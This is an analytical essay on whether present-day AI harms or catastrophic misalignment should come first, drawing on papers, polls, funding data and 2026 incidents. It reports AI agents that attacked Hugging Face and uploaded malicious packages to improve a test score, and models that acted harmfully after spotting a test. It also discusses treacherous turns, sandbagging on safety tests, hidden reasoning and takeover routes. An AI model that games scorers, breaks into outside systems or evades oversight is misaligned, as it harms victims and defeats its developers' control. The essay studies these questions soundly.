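Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has given the usual argument against putting present-day harms first. Silva quotes him as saying that once everyone is extinct, all these other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't remove obligations to people who are alive now. Australia's government, for example, had to cancel the unlawful Robodebt demands whether or not AI would one day threaten humanity.

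A better answer is that catastrophe is a matter of justice too. It would also kill people with little power, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp put human rights first and object to calculations in which huge numbers of hypothetical future people outweigh the rights of people today. But people alive today also have a right not to be killed by a company's experiment, so putting human rights first gives reason to prevent catastrophe even without counting future people.

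The justice argument applies most strongly to whoever did the harm. It gives a company that built a biased system a strong reason to fix that system before doing anything else. It is much less useful for deciding how a charity or a researcher who has harmed nobody should divide their time. The incidents of 2026 did not affect this argument either.

### Doubtful assumptions

Richards and colleagues also doubt that the catastrophe could happen. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment, and that current AI does none of these to people. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories. Each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint"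 at which people could see the danger and act.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar argument in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He says that even if we grant that machines will be superintelligent and want to take over, we still need an explanation of how they would kill every person, and he has never seen a convincing one.

This is a reasonable objection to predictions of extinction, but a catastrophe could kill a million people without killing everyone. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for instance if a government used it to control nuclear weapons. They attribute this risk to unreliable AI rather than superintelligence, and want more work on it.

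The checkpoints look less reassuring after July 2026, because they help only if people recognise them. Richards and colleagues expected people to know in advance when the risk was becoming credible, but OpenAI's staff got an early alert about the agents and let the run continue. However, a fully automated chain of mines and factories would be much harder to overlook than messages between agents, and nothing in 2026 brought one noticeably closer.

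The incidents did more to weaken the claim that AI behaved alarmingly only because people had scripted it to. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) examined a test that Hinton had described as evidence that a chatbot didn't want to be shut down. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, had told the model in that test to achieve its goal "at all cost". Three months after the article appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to break into it.

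People had still set the conditions. In Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Ball adds that the staff could have switched the system off at any time, "had they been paying attention". This is a good reason to blame OpenAI, but it isn't much comfort, because Wiener worried in 1960 that people would have a switch and not know when to use it.

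The dispute over what language models can do has also moved on since 2023. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* grants that regarding chatbots as a kind of autocomplete may have been defensible then, but questions whether it still is. Whether or not these systems understand anything, agents built on them have found security flaws that nobody knew about. Gebru and colleagues' warning against inflated claims is still sensible, but it no longer applies to the claim that these systems can do dangerous things on their own.

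#### Numbers from thin air

Ball also objects to the probabilities, writing that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent for extinction seems "plucked out of thin air". Müller and Spielkamp call such figures false precision. The odds of a coin toss can be worked out from many tosses, but there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to work out the odds of extinction, so surveys of experts only collect opinions.

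They are right that the numbers are opinions, but informed opinions can still be useful. Price and Connelly recall that NASA managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. But the engineers knew the parts that might fail, and nobody has that knowledge of a system that doesn't exist yet, so Hubinger's figure deserves less weight than theirs. Still, if the evidence is too thin to show that the risk is 10 per cent, it can't show that the risk is negligible either.

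Müller and Spielkamp also complain that people who talk about superintelligence treat it as inevitable when society could choose not to build it. This criticism applies to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote in 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, but not to the people who signed the pause letter, since they were asking companies to stop.

Thorstad notes that if the leading arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe are weak, there is a stronger case for spending money on poverty, global health and climate change, as well as on AI's immediate harms. This reason for putting present-day harms first therefore depends on whether his objections to the power-seeking argument succeed, and the incidents of 2026 didn't settle that.

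### Do warnings of doom sell AI?

Many critics think that warnings of extinction are a form of advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that people in the industry who predict human extinction are really telling the public how important they are and why they should get more money than any industry before them. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories win publicity and impress investors. Both articles appeared in September, shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning of his own.

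Futrelle, a left-wing writer who shares many of the critics' other complaints about AI companies, found this absurd. He points out in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (*The Nation*, 2026) that Coxon was attacking the company he had just left. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, had already answered the same charge against the extinction statement, which they helped to organise. Most of its signatories, including Brauner and Chan, were academics who didn't work for the industry.

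The companies' conduct in 2026 doesn't fit the blunt version well either. According to Futrelle, OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported the attack. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, an important store of shared software, but OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". Google kept quiet about its own incidents until a newspaper asked. Companies that wanted to advertise how dangerous their AI was would presumably have announced these incidents themselves.

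Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a more careful version of the charge that still stands. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real but says that even a sincere warning can work as an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and an investor may conclude that a machine able to end civilisation can surely do routine office work.

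But Serazio's own research suggests that fear doesn't sell AI to ordinary customers. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. If talk of doom helps AI companies sell anything, it probably helps them sell shares to investors rather than products to customers.

Marcus accepts that people at the AI companies believe their warnings, but claims that investors put in billions more every time someone says that AI will kill us all. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, according to figures from the 2024 *AI Index Report* that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They found no evidence that warnings caused the increase, and they think it more likely that ChatGPT's success produced both the investment and the worry. One of them works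 for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but the critics haven't produced evidence that the warnings did increase investment.

The warnings may attract money, but that has no bearing on whether they are true. That possible financial motive does justify asking outsiders to check what companies say about their unreleased models, since a company can gain either by exaggerating its system's power or by playing down an accident.

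#### Who gets the blame, and who writes the rules

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a related criticism about power. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the extinction statement, they argued that the executives who signed it were also proposing regulations that would strengthen their own position. They warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. This is a reason to have someone else write the rules rather than to have none, and Lazar and colleagues don't suggest otherwise.

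In 2026 the same concern came up over how people described the incidents. Ball objects to reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", because such reports draw attention away from the company that built the agents and ran the test. Gebru and colleagues had made the same point three years earlier, writing that accountability belongs with a system's builders. The incidents strengthened this argument, because OpenAI's mistakes in supervising its agents are among the best-documented facts about the attack. But even if OpenAI is responsible, investigators still have to find out why its agents acted as they did.

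### Learning from real cases

Lazar and colleagues recommend working on "the things we can study, understand and control", meaning existing systems, their immediate successors and the institutions around them. People who work on real cases can find out whether a remedy works, while someone who designs a defence against an imagined superintelligence may never learn that it was useless. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined hospital software that underrated Black patients' needs, for example, they could calculate how many more Black patients a corrected version would select.

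Richards and colleagues apply this reasoning to manipulation. People can already develop training and software against AI-assisted scams, as they have against fraudulent e-mails, and see whether fewer people fall for the scams. They write that speculating about how a superintelligent system might manipulate people is interesting but gives nobody a concrete way to prevent it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the literature and came to a similar conclusion in *AI going rogue?*. They would shift attention from the worst possible outcome to how people build AI into society, because any future with AI has to start from there.

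Price and Connelly reply that novel dangers don't allow learning by trial and error. Their main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers had argued for hours that the rubber seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them.

But the example also supports Lazar and colleagues. The engineers were worried because seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, so they had learned from small failures how a large one might happen. People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe also need small failures to study, and in 2023 they had few that involved capable systems acting in the real world.

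Misalignment researchers now have many more cases to study, including the Hugging Face attack and the incident that Anthropic turned into a test for newer models. Because some of this research now involves real cases with victims, the argument from feedback weakened more in 2026 than any other argument for putting present-day harms first. It still applies to the final step towards catastrophe, since nobody has seen an AI system make a lasting bid for control, but waiting for an example would be a poor way to learn how to prevent one.

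Lazar and colleagues also assumed that most people who signed the extinction statement thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. If the signatories thought it was close, they wrote, the industry's leaders should shut down their data centres at once. By September 2026 some insiders were saying publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Those forecasts may be wrong, but they make it harder to set the danger aside as distant. With the data centres still running, it is also easier to accuse the people building AI of not acting on their own beliefs.

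### Mollick and Ball

Two of the best-known critics of the warnings in the autumn of 2026 disagreed about whether the danger was real. In an interview for Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, said that "obviously we should worry" about an apocalypse. He complains that the subject crowds out everything else, including what AI is doing to schools and how governments could encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

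Ball thinks an AI apocalypse is a fantasy, although he believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes instead. In October, he argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real mistake was to let the industry set the terms of the debate. He thinks technology companies have spent years claiming to employ geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they now believe it themselves.

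More evidence of dangerous misalignment ought to change Ball's mind but not Mollick's, because Mollick already accepts the danger and would still want someone to work on jobs and schools. Mollick might be satisfied if those subjects got more attention while worry about catastrophe stayed the same, but Ball would not, because he thinks the worry itself is misguided.

Mollick's argument depends on whether attention to one danger takes attention from the other. Researchers have begun to test this in experiments. Price and Connelly find the idea absurd because they think people can attend to both. Richards and colleagues answer that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that researchers have limited time. Brauner and Chan call the choice a false dichotomy and suggest measures they think would reduce both dangers, such as independent audits of AI companies and more public money for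 research outside the industry.

Mollick isn't strictly arguing for putting present-day harms first, either. He describes his worries as things that are "already going to happen", and most of the job losses he wants governments to prepare for are still forecasts.

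## Are present-day harms and catastrophic misalignment one problem?

Present-day harms and catastrophic misalignment share several causes, and some remedies address both. To that extent, people who work on one problem are also working on the other, and it matters less which gets priority. But other remedies for today's harms would do nothing about a capable system with the wrong goal, and a few might make it more dangerous.

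### Shared causes

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, argue that people worried about present-day harms and people worried about catastrophic misalignment agree on a good deal, despite their public quarrel. Both camps worry about competitive pressure, companies' limited accountability and the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. They also support many of the same policies. According to the paper, one of the basic disagreements between the camps is over how likely it is that anyone will build AI that people can't control.

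Poor proxies have caused harms of very different sizes. They led hospital software to pass over sick Black patients, GPT-4o to flatter its users, and OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face for a test score. Developers also understand their systems poorly. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its explanation of its models' attacks.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call competition between developers a "risk amplifier", along with corporate indifference and poor coordination. A company competing to release a product first has less time to test it for faults, whether racial bias or a tendency to break into other people's computers.

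These causes don't account for harms that people intend, such as Grok's sexual deepfakes.

When present-day harms and catastrophic misalignment share a cause, one remedy can address both. For example, a law that makes developers pay for the harm their systems do gives them a reason to look for both bias and dangerous goals. But liability works less well as the harm grows. If courts valued each life at $10 million, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. No developer could pay that, and if a much smaller disaster would already bankrupt a developer, it has no further financial reason to prevent the larger one.

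Outside audits can also serve both aims if the auditors test for both. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position*, a conference paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", that the European Union's AI Act discusses audits without distinguishing between those meanings. An auditor might therefore check whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the main worry is discrimination, or the other way round.

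### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Some researchers see a closer connection, in which present-day harms themselves grow into a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, from *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission does little harm but the total does a great deal.

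In her account, many separate AI systems first do limited harm in different parts of society. The harms then spread from one part to another, as when job losses add to political unrest. Each harm makes society less able to cope with the next, until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made it hard to know what to believe, and surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack that uses AI then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and false stories make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

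The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is the last one, from a severe crisis to a permanent collapse. She acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world economy recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, so we can't use her account to tell how close any society is to one.

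Her distinction is still useful for checking whether a safety plan has gaps, because a plan that would stop a sudden takeover might do nothing about a slow decline. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* uses it to argue that a model of how humanity might survive AI considers too few of the ways AI could threaten it.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes more precisely how one harm could worsen another. Bales assumes that no AI agent has an insatiable goal and that people can keep up with the pace of change. Bales then argues that AI will do several kinds of harm, that these will interact to do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the total will be catastrophic.

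Bales supports the second claim mainly by arguing that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with any others. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 100 extra emergencies a day. They can cope with a cyberattack that causes 60 a day, or with a disease outbreak that causes 60 a day, but if both happen at once, 20 patients a day go untreated. Bales gives three other ways AI could weaken a society's response. Inequality and unemployment could cause political conflict that weakens the state. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities would have less reason to act. Disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what the problem is.

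For the third claim, Bales suggests three routes from crisis to catastrophe. In the first, a small group could gain lasting control. In the second, competition could push companies and governments to hand over decisions until AI systems ran society with no person in charge. In the third, an AI system could deliberately seize power. The earlier crises would make this easier, because AI would already control more and a weakened society would be slower to notice and resist. A system could then succeed with less ability, and might try even if it wanted power less.

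Bales calls all three routes speculative and claims only that they deserve more study. Bales also focuses on interactions that make matters worse, but notes that a dramatic accident could instead lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, regulators adopted new circuit breakers. Judging how likely a polycrisis is would require weighing both kinds of interaction, which Bales doesn't attempt.

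### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden collapse or a power-seeking AI system. They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

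Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could remove this dependence. Their evidence includes countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need their citizens' taxes less and can more easily ignore them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, including management and administration.
2. Companies and governments that keep people in these roles lose ground to those that don't.
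3. People earn less and pay less tax, so they have less influence over both.
4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to shape politics and public opinion, which speeds up the replacement of people.
5. People eventually control too few resources to change course, and perhaps too few to meet their basic needs.

For much of this time the economy might be growing quickly and most people might be getting richer, so the loss of influence would be easy to miss. The obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

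The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it. In their accounts, the public is mostly passive. Workers have often fought back, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 to demand limits on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Countries also differ in how they regulate AI and protect workers, which makes the same outcome everywhere less likely.

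Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. But governments would gain that power late in the process they describe, and until then people could still vote and strike. The argument therefore depends on competition between countries being strong enough to override voters' objections while voters still have power. That is possible, since a country that adopted AI slowly might fear falling behind its rivals, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show that it is likely. The declines in hiring measured so far would be a very early stage of the process, if they are part of it at all.

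Jedlička's criticism isn't entirely reassuring, because resistance could bring its own dangers. Jedlička predicts possible conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their income to it. The expectation of very powerful AI could also disrupt society before anyone builds it.

All three accounts connect present-day harm to catastrophe, but they deal much less with misalignment. In the gradual story, the economy and the state might stop serving people even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario could be misuse, and Bales assumes that AI systems won't be the insatiable agents of the older arguments. The clearest link to misalignment is Bales's takeover route, in which present-day harms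 would make a misaligned system more dangerous. Someone who accepts these accounts therefore has a reason to work on jobs, disinformation and inequality, but can't expect that work to prevent misalignment.

### Hidden aims and final failures

The case for treating catastrophic misalignment as a separate problem begins with deception. Researchers could find the fault in the biased hospital software because it ranked patients the same way whether or not anyone was checking. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Grey and Segerie call the change in behaviour that would follow a "treacherous turn".

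Ordinary testing tells people much less if dangerous models can recognise the tests and behave well during them. Suppose testers believe there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and harmless models always pass. If the tests expose nine out of ten dangerous models, a pass reduces that chance to about 1 per cent. But if every dangerous model recognises the tests and behaves well, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent, however many tests of the same kind people run.

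Nobody has found a system that hid a lasting plan to take control. The newer Claude models did recognise that Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident wasn't real, but they acted harmfully only after recognising this, which is the reverse of a treacherous turn.

The other difference, that people may not survive to learn from the first failure, applies only to the worst outcomes. Grey and Segerie distinguish between recoverable disasters, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, and disasters that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. After a disaster that killed a million people, investigators could still study what went wrong and governments could act on the findings.

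### When greater competence adds to the danger

Bristow and colleagues think that reducing present-day harms and preventing catastrophic misalignment overlap so much that progress on one is likely to be progress on the other. Jha and colleagues disagree. They accept that some work helps both, such as removing harmful material from training data, but say they have found no published argument that the two aims support each other in general.

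They distinguish *harm from incompetence*, which happens because a system is bad at a task, from *harm from misdirected competence*, which happens because it is good at doing something people don't want. This resembles the distinction between mistakes and misalignment, except that misdirected competence also covers misuse. An AI takeover would have to be harm from misdirected competence, but present-day harms can be either. Cruise's robotaxi did harm through incompetence, while the hospital software did harm by being good at predicting the wrong thing.

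Greater competence can help with one kind of harm and worsen the other. This happens even among present-day harms. A more accurate face-recognition system would lead to fewer wrongful arrests like that of Robert Williams, but it would also be a better tool for a government that wanted to track protesters. Jha and colleagues describe several similar conflicts between reducing present-day harm and preventing a takeover:

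- **Invented facts.** A chatbot that makes fewer factual errors spreads less misinformation, but a system with the wrong goal could use the same accuracy to plan better.
- **Awareness of its situation.** A model that understands where and how people are using it may avoid some mistakes. It may also recognise a safety test and deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous skill.
- **Inoffensive reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training them to keep it free of objectionable content may please users, but it may also teach a model to hide its intentions while it goes on misbehaving.
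- **Flattery.** A model needs a firmer grasp of the facts to contradict a deluded user, and this may also make it more aware of its situation. Developers would gain more power to overrule what users believe, too, which could worry people who fear gradual disempowerment.

Jha and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure the size of these effects. For example, they don't establish how much reducing a model's invented facts improves its ability to scheme against its makers.

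The incidents of 2026 suggest that the first two effects can either reduce harm or increase it. If OpenAI's agents had understood how the scorer worked, they might still have cheated, but they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face for clues. Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked less often when it had clearer information. A better understanding of the situation would have reduced the harm in these cases, but it would make a system more dangerous if that system was determined to do harm and needed only to know when nobody was watching.

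### Two remedies compared

A law could require AI companies to report serious incidents promptly and confidentially to a public body, which could then warn other companies. For present-day harms, the reports could show which safeguards fail and how often. Regular reports might help investigators notice, before several families have gone to court, that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations.

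The same law would help with misaligned agents. OpenAI staff saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report at that point would have let outsiders ask what OpenAI was doing about it.

Incident reporting works for both kinds of harm because it gives people information they need to correct a system, whatever is wrong with it. In both cases, the law would need penalties for incomplete reports like Cruise's, and companies can't report what they don't notice. A misaligned system that successfully hid its aims would produce no reports, so reporting helps with misalignment only while the failures are visible and small enough to survive.

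Suppose developers reduce an agent's chance of error at each step from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If a task has 20 steps and a single error ruins it, the agent's success rate rises from about 12 per cent to about 82 per cent. If the agent processes medical prescriptions, fewer patients would get the wrong drug, and the benefit would begin at once.

But if the 20 steps are a plan to break into a company's computers, the same reduction in errors makes the plan about seven times as likely to succeed. Fewer errors make the agent better at pursuing whatever goal it has, but they don't correct a wrong goal. Developers should still make the prescription agent reliable, because its errors would hurt patients now, but they would also need separate safeguards against a wrong goal, such as limiting which computers the agent can reach and requiring a pharmacist to approve each prescription.

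## Do the two priorities compete for attention, money and law?

People who prioritize misaligned AI and people who prioritize today's harms can agree on most remedies and still compete for legislators' time and foundations' grants. Several critics, including Ethan Mollick, say that talk of catastrophe already draws attention away from present-day harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings of extinction attracted investment in AI. They add that even if the warnings did, it wouldn't follow that the extra investment made people neglect today's harms.

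The answer may also differ between attention, money and law. People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about jobs, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. A parliament can address both dangers in one law, or it can spend a year on one and never get to the other.

### Experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the best test of the claim about attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

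One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

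The table gives the average change in these ratings among people who read the headlines about existential threats.

| What people rated | Scale | First measured | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
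| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Some of these changes may be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before the experiments. If all 69 were false and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking true, three or four would look true. After a correction for this, only three changes in the table remained statistically clear: the two increases for existential harm and the February increase for immediate harm. So in February, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms.

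The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result in the table that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction. People who had read about extinction seemed to think immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The larger experiment in June didn't repeat this result. Its published figures imply the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. That makes a large distraction effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

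Participants in June thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but gave the two about the same score for impact. A ten-point scale may be too short to show that the end of humanity would be worse than biased software, so the ratings are a poor guide to which danger people would put first if they had to choose.

Participants in the experiments could also rate both dangers highly, so their answers didn't measure competition for something scarce, such as space on a newspaper's front page. They answered after reading five headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage, and they were ordinary members of the public rather than the editors, legislators and grant-makers who set priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly concludes that the result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals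 but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. The review contrasts the result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

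When the study came out, Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written one of the critical essays of 2023, said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting individuals, which the study tested, and distracting the coalitions that influence policy. He thought neither had happened, and that campaigners for AI ethics and AI safety had often benefited from each other's work even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

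### Public opinion after the agent incidents

The summer of 2026 was a less controlled but more realistic test, because the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from Anthropic's staff kept catastrophe in the news. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also reports that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. That share should have fallen if the news about rogue agents had distracted people from everyday harms.

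The March survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on a poll of 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both.

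One person interviewed for that article, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator*.

Making people choose between fears gives pollsters a clearer ranking, but it can't show that one fear has displaced another, because respondents can't answer "both". In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52 per cent aren't all worried about present-day harm, since they would include someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters lean towards economic disruption when asked whether that or loss of human control worries them more.

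Public opinion of AI in general seems to have become more negative. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI is harming society rose from 36 to 39 per cent in the month to late September, though the margin of error was three points, so the change could be chance. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, which returned it to about its 2023 level. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, August 2026) also reports growing concern among young adults, who fear that AI will take jobs.

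Searches and social media show a similar pattern after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, and well-known critics of present-day harms, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained followers faster than before. Copyright may be an exception. Searches for it also rose overall, but after adjusting for interest in AI as a whole, they tended to be lower when interest in extinction was high. This is all weak evidence about the warnings' effects, because ChatGPT was also increasing interest in AI generally.

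### Which warnings make people act?

Concern affects policy only if people act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would most likely move them to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

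Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most population groups.

This method forces people to make trade-offs, so it measures relative appeal. Suppose someone finds a message about jobs very persuasive, two others nearly as persuasive, and a message about extinction slightly less so. They have to mark the extinction message as least compelling, even though it persuaded them too. The survey also recorded what people said would persuade them, not whether they signed anything.

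Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete harms close to people's lives persuade better than abstract ones. Their results only partly support this, because messages about inequality and mental health also did badly, and AI's effects on both are close to many people's lives. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, but no single message explains the poor result for inequality. Campaigners against biased software may therefore find the public almost as hard to mobilise as campaigners against extinction do.

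Jobs also have drawbacks as a campaign theme. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their work but seldom connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

One of the three organisations behind the study is an advocacy group that wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The group proposes to use worries about jobs and children to build public demand for AI regulation, and to use that demand to get rules against catastrophe as well. Some evidence suggests this could work. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until news reports in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides. But the demand may produce the wrong law. For example, a rule that limits how chatbots talk to teenagers would not stop an agent from breaking into a company's servers.

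The same researchers had surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that the public ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment among important problems. At that time, other subjects drew far more attention away from both priorities than either priority could have drawn from the other.

### Who pays for what

Money is more limited than concern, but grants for work on present-day harms continued after the extinction warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That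 November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present-day harms. Foundations might have given even more if nobody had talked about extinction.

There are no complete accounts of later spending on either priority, so any comparison of 2025 with 2026 has to rely on announcements. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, but the money covers education and the arts as well as work and democracy. Some of it may also replace grants the foundations would have made anyway.

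Research on misaligned AI has also attracted new money. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of research on catastrophic AI risk, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. The British government's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend, began with £15 million in July 2025 and had £27 million by February 2026, partly from OpenAI. These announcements aren't enough to tell which priority's funding grew faster.

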